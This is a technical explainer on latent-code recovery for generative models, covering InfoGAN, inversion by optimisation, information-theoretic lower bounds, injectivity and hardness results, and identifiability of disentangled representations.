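# Recovering a generator's latent code with a second network, and what this shows about the model

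## Generators, latent codes and networks that recover them

A generative model consists of one or more neural networks that produce new images, sounds or text resembling the examples in its training data. Many such models start from an input that does not obviously describe the result, such as a list of random numbers, a category label or the seed of a random number generator. This input is the latent code, and the network that turns it into an output is the generator. In code recovery, a second network or a search procedure estimates the code from the output alone. Work on the problem grew quickly around 2016, partly because anyone who wants to edit a photograph with a generator first needs a code for that photograph. Researchers also wanted to understand what generators do with their inputs. A generator learns this in training and nobody specifies it, so a code that a second network can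 recover from the output is evidence about what the generator learned.

### From code to output

Suppose a face generator takes 100 numbers as input. The experimenter draws each number at random between −1 and 1, and the generator computes a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers (three colour values per pixel). The same 100 numbers always give the same face, and a new draw gives a different one. None of the 100 numbers stands for age or glasses when training starts, and nobody assigns such meanings later.

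Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built an influential early generator of this kind for pictures of rooms, and trained the same kind of network on about 350,000 cropped faces. They averaged the codes of three faces that shared a visible feature, added and subtracted such averages, and got new faces with roughly the features expected from the arithmetic. The results were unstable when they used only one face per feature. The codes therefore had some usable structure that nobody had designed.

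In symbols, z is the code, G is the generator and G(z) is the output. Some generators also take an input c, a part of the code that the experimenter reserves for a category or feature, such as a choice among ten values in a generator of handwritten digits.

How a model uses its code depends on its training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In the basic version, the discriminator receives only the image, not the code. The training procedure doesn't specify what any part of the code should do, and a trained GAN has no component that maps an image back to a code.

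A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns a training image into a probability distribution over codes, usually a bell curve for each number in the code. Its decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Both train together on a loss with two terms. One measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and the other measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed standard one. Because of the second term, a user can later draw a code from the standard distribution and run the decoder alone as a generator.

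Diffusion models start from an array of pure noise, the same size as the image or a compressed version of it. In training, researchers add noise to real images and train a network to predict the added noise. To generate an image, they apply the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The starting noise is the latent code, and in practice a single integer seed fixes it. A text prompt is often a further input. Some sampling methods add fresh noise at every step, so the starting array alone does not determine the image. If the model works directly on pixels, the starting noise for a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, compared with 100 in the latent code of the face generator above.

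### Three ways to get the code back

A researcher can train the recovery network together with the generator. The best-known example is *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016). At each training step, the procedure draws noise z and a code c, the generator makes an image from both, and the recovery network, called the Q-network, estimates c from the image alone. For a categorical variable, the Q-network outputs a probability for each possible value, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value drawn. For a continuous variable, it outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the curve's density at the value drawn. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce this loss, so the Q-network becomes better at estimating c, and the generator shifts towards images from which c is easier to estimate. The generator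 also continues to train against the discriminator.

The generator is also trained on that loss because, in an ordinary GAN, it can succeed while producing the same range of images for every value of c. When Chen and colleagues added a Q-network to an ordinary GAN but did not use the Q-network's loss to train the generator, they found little information about c in the images.

A recovery network can also be trained jointly with the generator without comparing codes directly. In *Adversarial Feature Learning*, Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) trained a recovery network that receives only real images, for which no true code exists. Their discriminator classifies pairs of images and codes instead of single images. Each pair is either a real image with the code that the recovery network outputs for it, or a generated image with the code that produced it. Donahue and colleagues proved that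 the generator and the recovery network can make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable only if each network inverts the other. In their experiments, the networks inverted each other approximately but rarely exactly.

All this requires access to the generator while it is still in training. With a frozen generator, the researcher trains only the recovery network, and can do so for a model that somebody else has already trained. The researcher draws many codes z, runs each through the generator G, and trains a network R to predict the code from the image. The simplest loss is the distance between z and R(G(z)). In the survey *GAN Inversion*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that this loss alone is too weak to train an accurate network, and most methods add a term that measures how well the recovered code reproduces the image.

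*Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs* (Chai, Wulff and Isola, 2021) trains the second network with a loss that has three parts: the squared pixel difference between the image and the image regenerated from the recovered code, a perceptual difference computed by a separate vision network, and the difference between the true and recovered codes. ProGAN, a GAN for high-resolution images, rescales every code to a standard length before using it. The length therefore carries no information, and the third part of the loss compares only the codes' directions, using one minus the cosine similarity. For StyleGAN, the third part is squared error, and the recovered code is not the random input z. StyleGAN first passes z through a small network to get an intermediate vector w of 512 numbers, and a user can feed a separate w to each layer of the generator, which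 makes 9,216 numbers in the 18-layer version. The second network predicts these layer-wise vectors. Researchers therefore have to state which code they recover, since a good score for w is not direct evidence about z.

Their tests of the loss also show that a network can find a code that gives nearly the right image without being trained to match the code the experimenter drew. When they left out the code term for a generator of church images, the average pixel error of the regenerated images stayed at 0.194, and the perceptual error rose only from 0.291 to 0.305.

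Donahue and colleagues also tried this plain kind of network, which they called a latent regressor, and objected that it never receives a real photograph. Its features were slightly worse than those from their own design for recognising objects in photographs (57.1 against 58.9 on a 100-point precision scale after retraining all layers), and equally good on handwritten digits. The objection matters less for studying the generator, since the images of interest are the generated ones.

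Inversion by optimisation searches for the code directly, without training a second network. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, start from a random code, generate its image, measure the pixel difference from the target image, and move the code a small step in the direction that reduces the difference. They repeat this until the code stops improving, keeping the generator's weights fixed throughout. The method needs no training set, but the search starts again for every new image. It can take more than a minute, according to Chai and colleagues, whereas a trained recovery network needs a single pass. Many methods now combine the two, using a recovery network to supply the starting point for the search. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey that also covers diffusion models, describes work on GANs as moving towards such hybrids.

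### Scoring a recovery

For a category, the natural score is accuracy, the share of outputs for which the recovery network's most probable value is the one the experimenter drew. With ten equally likely values, guessing gets 10 per cent. For continuous codes, the usual scores are squared error, averaged over the numbers in the code, and cosine similarity, which is 1 when the recovered code points in the same direction as the true one and close to 0 for two unrelated codes of 100 numbers. All test outputs should come from newly drawn codes not used in training.

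If each number in a code is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, guessing zero for every number, without looking at the image, gives an average squared error of about 1. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Egan, Zhang and Shen, 2018) trained a GAN with 100 inputs on photographs of food, generated images from 100 random codes, and tried to recover each code by optimisation, which took 20,000 steps and 70 to 75 seconds per code. The plain search ended with an error below 0.1 for 41 codes, but for another 41 the error was 1 or more, no better than guessing zero. The average across all 100 codes was 0.864.

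They then changed only the search. Whenever a number in the estimated code drifted to a value that is improbable under the bell curve, the procedure was likely to replace it with a new random draw. The best variant recovered 91 of the 100 codes with an error below 0.1. The generator and its images were the same in both runs, so the information was already there and the plain search had got stuck. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that a code is missing.

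Creswell and Bharath could not compute a score of this kind, because their targets were real handwritten characters that had not been generated from a code. They instead reported average pixel error, which was between 0.020 and 0.045 on characters from alphabets absent from the training data. These reconstructions are good, but the error measures the range of images the generator can produce, not whether the search would recover a known code. They note the underlying difficulty that, although each code gives one image, several codes may give the same image.

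### Free labels, and the difference from a probing classifier

Training a network to predict something normally requires people to label examples. Here the experimenter drew the code behind each generated output, so they already know the right answer. Donahue and colleagues describe the code as a "label" that came "for free". The experimenter can also generate a practically unlimited number of examples. Chai and colleagues trained one of their networks on 500,000 batches of 16 generated images, eight million in all, with no annotations.

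A probing classifier, the more familiar tool for examining a neural network, is trained on different data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. For example, a researcher might take a model that judges whether a review is positive and train a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb. This requires people to label the words beforehand, and the researcher has to decide in advance to look for parts of speech.

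The recovery network takes the finished output as its input, instead of the activations, and predicts a quantity that was a cause of that output. A probe may detect a word's part of speech in the activations even if the model doesn't use it, because part of speech is correlated with the rest of the sentence. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes detected properties that could not have helped the model with its task. Recovering a random code avoids this problem. If the experimenter drew the code independently of everything else, and a network predicts it above chance from new outputs, then the code must have affected those outputs.

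Unlike a human label such as "noun", which names a category people already have, the free label means nothing by itself. If the thirty-seventh number of the code was 0.8, that value was drawn at random, and someone still has to find out what, if anything, it does to the face.

### Three questions about a successful recovery

Suppose a recovery network correctly predicts which of ten values c took for 95 per cent of new images. People have drawn different conclusions from results like this, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

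The score alone shows whether the code is present in the output, provided that the test outputs are new and the network had no other access to c. The mutual information between code and output measures how much of the code is present, in bits.

The recovery network's score does not show whether the code corresponds to something people recognise. Chen and colleagues contrast natural features of a face, such as eye colour or expression, with an artificial feature, whether the image contains an even or odd number of red pixels. A generator could store one bit of its code in either way. It could also store the code in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a network that reads this pattern would score just as well as one that reads eye colour. Finding out whether the code is recognisable requires changing one latent variable while holding the others fixed, then looking at what changes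 in the image or having people or an independent classifier describe the change.

The correspondence could be a fact about the generator or about the recovery network. Belinkov raises the same problem for probes, whose high accuracy may reflect what they learned from their own training data. Memorising is less of a risk with random codes, because past codes do not help a network predict the next one. But when the two networks are trained together, the generator adapts to the recovery network, so any orderly code that results is a product of both. A frozen generator cannot adapt, but it is still hard to determine how much each network contributes to the correspondence.

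Chai and colleagues gave a photograph of a horse with its head missing to a recovery network trained on partly masked images. The network produced a code from which the frozen generator generated a complete horse. They interpret such completions and collages as a sign that the generator's code already represents the parts of a scene separately. They also suggest that the recovery network learned a representation of objects. When they used a network that had not been trained on masked images, the result was not a realistic horse, which suggests that a good part of the credit belongs to the recovery network.

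## What successful recovery proves mathematically

When a recovery network predicts codes well from new outputs, its average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between code and output. This bound holds for any generator and any recovery network. It applies only to how much information the code and output share, not to whether the code means anything to a person.

### From the network's loss to a number of bits

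Before seeing an output, an observer's uncertainty about the code is its entropy H(c), the average of −log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the probability with which the experimenter draws c. For ten equally likely values the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Now imagine an ideal observer who knows the generator exactly and has unlimited time to compute. After seeing an output x, this observer gives each code a new probability p(c|x), called the posterior. The uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy H(c|x), the average of −log₂ p(c|x). Mutual information is the reduction:

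I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

The experimenter chose the distribution of codes and so knows H(c), but usually has no way to compute the true posterior of a large generator. The recovery network supplies a substitute, the probability q(c|x) that it assigns to code c when given x. The logarithm of the true posterior splits into two parts:

log p(c|x) = log q(c|x) + log [p(c|x) / q(c|x)]

Averaging both sides over pairs of codes and outputs, written E, turns the left side into −H(c|x). Substituting this into the definition gives

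I(c; x) = H(c) + E[log q(c|x)] + E[log (p(c|x) / q(c|x))]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and q, averaged over outputs. It is never negative. For natural logarithms, log t is at most t − 1, so for any one output the average of log(q/p), weighted by p, is at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the sign makes the divergence zero or more. Dropping it leaves the bound:

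I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[log q(c|x)]

The second term on the right is the negative of the recovery network's average loss, so the guaranteed information is the entropy of the code minus that loss. Chen and colleagues prove in a short lemma that the loss can be measured on the codes actually drawn, without sampling from the unknown posterior.

Barber and Agakov derived the bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), before GANs existed, for a sender and a receiver on a noisy channel. They noted that it is exact when q equals the true posterior. In one of their examples, which resembles code recovery, several mobile phones each send a random bit, and a base station has to work out the bits from the overlapping signals. The entropy is one bit per phone, so the bound gives a fair comparison of decoders on the same channel. Inverting the matrix that mixed the signals scored worse than a linear decoder tuned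 to maximise the bound.

Suppose there are ten equally likely codes and a network identifies the right one 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, and that its errors fall evenly on the other nine codes. It gives probability 0.9 to its first choice and 0.1/9, about 0.011, to each of the others. The loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, when the first choice is correct and 6.49 bits when it is wrong, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.49, or 0.79 bits. Subtracting this from the code's entropy, log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, shows that the output contains at least 2.54 bits of information about the code (calculated from unrounded figures).

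A network with the same accuracy can give a worse bound. If it always puts 0.999 on its first choice, the loss on each error is 13.1 bits, the average loss rises to 1.31 bits, and the bound falls to 2.01 bits, even though the images are the same. Replacing the network's probabilities with its measured accuracy, which is also a legitimate q, returns the bound to 2.54 bits. Predictable errors raise the bound. If the true value is always one particular alternative when the network is wrong, a network that puts the remaining 0.1 on that alternative has an average loss of only 0.47 bits, and the output carries at least 2.85 bits.

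For a categorical code, the bound cannot exceed H(c), and when it reaches H(c), the mutual information between the code and the output is at its maximum. Chen and colleagues report this for InfoGAN with a ten-valued code on handwritten digits. Their bound quickly rose to about 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), which is the entropy of that code.

In joint training, a rise in the bound can come from either a better recovery network or a generator whose images carry more information. Barber and Agakov's original algorithm alternates between improving the two. When the generator is frozen, any rise in the bound comes from the recovery network.

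### Why a failed recovery gives no upper bound

The loss may be high because the output contains little information about the code or because q is far from the true posterior, and the loss alone does not show which.

Encryption gives an extreme example of the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. Suppose the code is 128 random bits, and the generator encrypts them with a fixed secret key stored in its weights, then puts one encrypted bit in the last binary digit of each of 128 pixels. Each output determines its code exactly, so the mutual information is 128 bits. But a recovery network that sees only codes and images would have to break the cipher to recover the code. If it cannot, the best it can do is assign each bit a probability of 1/2. Its log loss is then 128 bits, so the bound is zero.

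Chen and colleagues took this risk when they concluded that an ordinary GAN's images held little information about the code. They assumed that their Q-network was flexible enough to be close to the true posterior. That is plausible for a ten-valued code and small images of digits, but the low score cannot confirm it. They also say that an ordinary GAN with a different architecture might produce images that hold more information about the code.

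*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute an upper bound on mutual information when the distribution of outputs for each given code is known. A VAE's encoder has an explicit formula for the corresponding distribution. A GAN's generator that also takes noise z does not, because one would have to add up the contributions of every z that could have produced a given image.

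The lower bound is much easier to certify. In code recovery, the experimenter knows the code's entropy exactly and only has to estimate an average loss. Most uses of mutual information lack this advantage. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method valid for every possible distribution can reliably certify more than about 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, because entropy is hard to bound from below using samples alone. With 1,000 samples, that limit is about 27 bits, however much information there really is. In code recovery, if a code has 100 random bits and the average loss on new outputs is 10 bits, the estimated bound is 90 bits, and 1,000 samples may well be enough to support it.

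A network that occasionally gives almost no probability to the true code has rare, huge losses that a small test set can miss. Mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into its output caps these losses. With ten possible codes, a 1 per cent mixture gives each code a probability of at least 0.001, so no single loss exceeds 10 bits.

### Injective generators, and infinite information

A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output. If a generator is injective, each output has exactly one code, so the ideal observer recovers that code without error. This holds whatever the generator has learned, whether it produces excellent faces in which every variable controls a recognisable feature or turns codes into meaningless static.

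Injectivity also complicates the comparison with the ordinary GAN. If its generator is jointly injective in z and c, the image determines c as well and carries the full 3.32 bits of information about it, even if changing c has no consistent visible effect and the Q-network does no better than chance. An ordinary GAN can "ignore" its code in the sense that people and networks can't distinguish the range of images for one value from the range for another, even though tiny differences between the images still determine the value.

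If a code is continuous and the generator is injective, the mutual information between the code and the output is infinite. Suppose the code is one variable, uniform between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 2ᵏ equal bins. The output determines the bin, which gives k bits of information. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that the mutual information between continuous quantities is the supremum of the values obtained from such binnings. Since k can be as large as one likes, these values have no upper limit.

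Consider a code of independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and a recovery network with average squared error s. If q is a normal distribution with variance s centered on each prediction, the lower bound is ½ log₂(1/s) bits per number. Guessing zero every time gives an error of 1 and a bound of 0 bits. An error of 0.1 gives 1.66 bits per number and an error of 0.01 gives 3.32, so a code of 100 numbers recovered with an error of 0.01 yields at least 332 bits.

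A computer's arithmetic makes the true figure finite, though still large. One hundred 32-bit numbers can hold up to 3,200 bits, and a 64-by-64 colour picture with 8 bits per colour value can hold up to 98,304. Rounding the picture may make neighbouring codes indistinguishable, in which case the generator is no longer strictly injective. Either way, the 332 bits depend as much on the network's capacity, its training and the precision of the arithmetic as on the generator. It makes little sense to report what fraction of a continuous code's information a network has recovered.

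Whether a generator is injective depends on its layers. Many generators use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output of a ReLU layer is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through this function. A positive output gives an exact equation for the inputs, whereas a zero shows only that the sum was not positive. Recovering n inputs from the exact equations requires at least n positive outputs. If the weights are random, about half the outputs are positive for a typical input, so a layer needs a little over 2n outputs.

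That is enough for a typical input, but not for every input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) constructs an exception for a layer with independent Gaussian weights and 2.1 outputs per input dimension. The exception is an input that points away from the average direction of the weight vectors. With high probability, it produces fewer positive outputs than it has dimensions. In an experiment with handwritten digits as inputs, reconstruction by gradient descent got worse near such points, even in the best of ten attempts.

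*The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) studies exactly how wide a random layer must be for no two inputs to produce the same output. A layer with well-chosen weights can be narrower. It can output both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x, so that 0.8 becomes (0.8, 0) and −0.3 becomes (0, 0.3). Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the input, so n inputs need only 2n outputs. When the experimenter draws test codes at random, rare collisions hardly affect the average recovery score, but they matter for the stronger claim that every code is recoverable.

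Some generators use LeakyReLU instead of ReLU. It multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.1, so it loses no information. A LeakyReLU layer is injective whenever its weight matrix has full column rank, meaning that the weighted sums determine the inputs. A separate injectivity theorem for language models covers the map from a prompt to internal activations.

### Finding the code efficiently

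Unlike an ideal observer, a real method has limited time to search for the latent code. Researchers have proved that some generators are easy to invert, but most of these proofs assume random weights.

Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, studied inversion by optimisation, which can get stuck at a code where every small step makes the match worse. They considered fully connected ReLU generators with independent Gaussian weights, in which each layer is wider than the one before by more than a logarithmic factor. They showed that, with high probability, the error falls in some direction from every code outside two small regions, one around the true code and one around a negative multiple of it. This was a first theoretical explanation of why plain gradient descent works as well as it does, although it doesn't guarantee that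 every run escapes the second region.

Inverting a generator one layer at a time requires less width. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) work backward from the output to the code, solving linear equations for the values in each previous layer. If each layer has at least 2.1 times as many units as the previous one and the weights are random, the method recovers a given code exactly and in polynomial time, with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as codes get longer. The guarantee is weaker when the output is noisy. For layers that expand at least fivefold, the bound on the error in the code grows by a fixed factor with each layer, so in a deep generator a tiny error in the image can produce a large one in the code.

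A network with independent random weights is untrained, so the best-understood cases of easy inversion are generators that have learned nothing. A high recovery score is therefore not by itself evidence of learning. Trained weights are neither independent nor Gaussian, and nobody has shown that these theorems hold for them in general.

Without such assumptions, the problem can be very hard. Lei and colleagues proved that, for four-layer ReLU generators with real-valued codes, deciding whether any code produces a given output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and none has a fast algorithm unless P equals NP.

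The proof turns a logic puzzle into a generator. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Keles and Hegde, 2023) gives a version that is easy to follow. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One such clause is "a or b or not d". Each entry of the code stands for a variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has one unit per clause, and the unit for this clause computes ReLU(−a − b + d − 2). If a and b are false and d is true, the clause fails and the unit outputs 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Any other setting of the three variables makes the sum negative, so the unit outputs 0. The second layer adds up the units' outputs, so a code that makes the generator output 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Two further layers extend the argument from entries of ±1 to arbitrary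 real numbers.

Keles and Hegde also showed that exact inversion takes about 2ⁿ steps for a code of n numbers, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. They showed that even approximate inversion, in the usual squared distance, takes exponential time under the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted both hypotheses in October 2026 with a faster algorithm and a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

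The hypotheses no longer support these running times, but the running times may still be right. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a failed hypothesis can have true consequences. The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypotheses. Little has changed in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026).

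These proofs matter less for training a recovery network than they may seem to. They concern the worst generator that anyone can construct, and the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary target has a code. The experimenter draws the codes at random and already knows that each test output has one. Showing that recovery is hard under those conditions takes a generator that is hard to invert on typical codes, such as the one with the cipher. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee, so a recovery network can fail because the computation is difficult, even when the output determines the code.

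### The same images from a rotated code

Suppose a generator draws a disc, with two independent code variables from a standard normal distribution. The first variable, z₁, sets the disc's size and the second, z₂, sets its brightness. Call this generator G. Now build a second generator that rotates the code by 45 degrees before passing it to G:

G′(z) = G(Rz), where Rz = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

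Raising z₁ by 1 in the new generator raises the disc's size and brightness by 0.71 of a unit each. Raising z₂ makes the disc smaller and brighter, so each variable now affects both properties instead of just one.

The density of a pair of standard normal numbers depends only on z₁² + z₂², which a rotation does not change. Rz therefore has the same distribution as z, and the two generators produce the same distribution of discs. A discriminator that receives only images cannot distinguish them. Recovery doesn't distinguish them either. Given a network that recovers the code of G, applying the reverse rotation to its output gives a network that recovers the code of G′. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the squared error and the cosine similarity are the same, and so is the mutual information.

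Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, illustrate the difference between disentangled and entangled generators with rows of paired faces. The codes in each pair differ in one variable, which is the same across a row. For the disentangled generator, the pairs in a row all differ in the same way, in fringe, smile or hair colour. For the entangled one, a viewer cannot easily tell what the variable does.

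The equality can fail if the recovery network treats the variables separately, as the Q-network in InfoGAN does for continuous codes. Suppose a network recovers size with a squared error of 0.01 and brightness with a squared error of 0.5, and the errors are independent. Separate bell curves then give a bound of 3.32 + 0.50 = 3.82 bits for G. For G′, each variable is an equal mixture of the two, with a squared error of 0.255, and separate bell curves give only 1.97 bits. If q allowed the errors to be correlated, the bound for G′ would also be 3.82 bits. In joint training, this kind of loss can therefore push a generator towards variables that separate what is easy to recover from what is hard. Those variables may happen to match what people recognise, but the information bound does not require them to.

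The rotation is a special case of a theorem that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any code with two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave its distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The code need not be normal. If it is uniform, for example, one can convert each variable to a normal one, rotate, and convert back. Since the outputs have the same distribution either way, no method that learns from outputs alone can tell which variables were the original ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

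A recovery experiment differs slightly from the theorem's setting because the experimenter knows the codes. The networks for G and G′ each recover their own generator's code correctly. The theorem concerns the earlier step of training a generator on images, which provide no basis for choosing between G and G′.

### Extra assumptions that restore the answer

Researchers call a latent variable identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The classic example is independent component analysis, which tries to separate a mixture into independent sources. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable. With several Gaussian sources the method fails, because rotating independent Gaussian sources of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the mixing can be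 any nonlinear function, the sources are not identifiable in general.

Observing an additional quantity for each example can help. *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021) describes a line of work that does this and assumes that the hidden factors are independent given that quantity. In the paper, Shaham, Katz and colleagues prove a theorem for two independent factors, one of which is observed. They train an encoder to produce a code from the data, and a decoder to reconstruct the data from the code and the observed factor. They also train a discriminator to predict the observed factor from the code, and the encoder to prevent this. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the observed factor, the code has the same entropy as the hidden factor, and the code and the observed factor together determine the hidden factor.

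In one experiment, a toy bulldog and a toy bunny rotate on discs at different speeds. One camera sees both figures and a second sees only the bulldog. The task is to recover the bunny's angle. The theorem allows more codes here than its title suggests. If the bunny's angle is uniform around the circle, a code equal to the sum of both angles satisfies every condition, because it is independent of the bulldog's angle and subtracting the bulldog's angle gives the bunny's. But by itself this code reveals nothing about the bunny. The theorem guarantees that the information is preserved, but it also allows the code to mix the two factors.

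More recently, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2025) proved that training an ordinary classifier to predict class labels can recover the underlying factors up to a linear transformation, under assumptions about how the classes are arranged among the factors. This rules out nonlinear distortion, but a linear transformation such as a rotation can still mix the factors, so the theorem does not guarantee separate variables for size and brightness.

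Such theorems apply to a generator only if their assumptions hold for its training data and training method. Labels or other side information can supply what the images lack, but a high recovery score can't, because a second network could recover the rotated code equally well.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Much of the trouble comes from the ideal observer, who can break ciphers and read infinitely many decimal places. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with a chosen class of predictors, V. The class might contain all linear predictors, or all networks of a certain architecture. The usable information that an output x gives about a code c is

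I_V(x → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c|x)

Here H_V(c|x) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when given the output, and H_V(c) is the lowest average loss without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, processing the output can create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. In the cipher example, a modest network can use practically none of the 128 bits until someone decrypts the pixels, after which it can use all of them.

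If the best network of a stated architecture does no better than chance, the output has no usable information for that architecture, even if an ideal observer could recover everything. The experimenter still has to find that network, and training may fall short of it, just as the search that Egan and colleagues first tried fell short for many codes. A measured score is therefore still a lower estimate, but of the information the architecture can use, which is more relevant than what an ideal observer could recover. Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated reliably from a finite sample when the class of networks is not too complex.

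The definition can also give a finite value when the information itself is infinite, if the class V limits precision. Suppose every predictor in V must output a bell curve with a fixed variance of ½ for each number. For a standard normal variable, the usable information is then 1 − s in natural units, where s is the lowest mean squared error that the class achieves. An ordinary squared-error score therefore converts directly into usable information, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect recovery. If V allows any variance, the usable information becomes infinite again when V contains an exact inverse.

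The rotation problem remains because most classes of neural network end in a linear layer, which can absorb a rotation. The usable information about the whole code is therefore the same for G and G′. A network may also use information that people cannot see. To measure what people can use, the class V would have to consist of human observers, or of predictors shown to miss what people miss.

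## Image generators trained together with a recovery network

Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on handwritten digits without labels, and its code came close to separating the ten digits. Later work on joint training found that some codes divide images in ways people would not, and that some networks pass information through patterns too faint to see.

### InfoGAN's training loop

Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into noise z, which supplies variety that nobody tries to interpret, and a code c, whose few variables are meant to control something recognisable. For MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, z has 62 numbers, and c has one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables between −1 and 1. The generator receives the ten-valued variable as ten numbers, a single 1 and nine 0s, so it has 74 inputs in all.

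The discriminator and the Q-network share most of their layers. An image passes through two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then a layer of 1,024 units. From there, one output layer computes the probability that the image is real, and a small branch with 128 units computes the estimate of c. The branch adds almost no computation to GAN training.

The full objective is

min over G and Q, max over D: V(D, G) − λL(G, Q)

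with

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, c)))]

L(G, Q) = H(c) + E[log q(c|G(z, c))]

V is the ordinary GAN objective, where x is a real image and D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to x being real. L is the lower bound on mutual information from the previous section. The weight λ sets how much recoverability matters relative to realism. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 for categorical codes and usually lower for continuous ones.

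Suppose the ten-valued variable is 3 in one training step, and the Q-network gives that value a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. The training procedure works backwards from this loss to find how each pixel would have to change to raise the probability, and then how the generator's weights would have to change to alter the pixels that way. If the Q-network later gives the right value a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. This loss doesn't measure whether a person would notice the change in the pixels. Only the term V restrains the generator, by penalising images that the discriminator can tell from real ones.

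### What the codes came to control

On MNIST, InfoGAN's bound on mutual information reached its maximum, while the bound for the ordinary GAN with a Q-network attached stayed low. Varying the ordinary GAN's ten-valued variable changed the images, but with no clear pattern.

In InfoGAN, each value of that variable mostly produced one digit. One of the continuous variables made the digits lean left or right, and the other made them narrower or wider. The generator also adjusted the strokes so that the tilted or stretched digits still looked like handwriting. The effects continued smoothly when Chen and colleagues pushed the continuous variables to −2 and 2, twice the range used in training.

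The ten-valued variable also served as a classifier. Because training used no labels, someone first had to match each of the ten values to the digit it mostly stood for. The error rate on MNIST digits was then 5 per cent, a good result for unsupervised training. The errors are cases where the code and the human categories disagree. This disagreement is also visible in the generated images, where a 7 turns up among the 9s.

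The results on other images are harder to judge. For computer-rendered faces, continuous variables controlled the head's direction and elevation, the lighting and the width of the face. For chairs, they controlled rotation and width. But Chen and colleagues used separate training settings for most of these properties. For chairs, they set the weight on the continuous variable to 10 to get rotation and to 0.05 to get width. For each property, they showed whichever of five runs most resembled earlier results from methods that use labels. These experiments show that InfoGAN can find such properties, but not how often an untuned run would find them.

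InfoGAN used ten categorical variables, each with ten values, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The paper illustrated four properties that the variables captured: head direction, glasses, hairstyle and emotion. Head direction is continuous, so the categorical code divided it into steps.

### What a high score means after joint training

InfoGAN is trained partly to maximise its recovery score, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show what the generator would have encoded without that reward. The best evidence on that is the low bound for the ordinary GAN, which is trained without the reward.

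The generator's groups mostly matched digits, which is more informative than the score. The loss rewarded the generator for making ten values distinguishable, and any ten distinguishable groups of realistic images would have earned the same reward. The match with digits therefore reflects both MNIST and which differences these networks pick up easily. MNIST also has ten classes of similar size, which suits a code with ten equally likely values.

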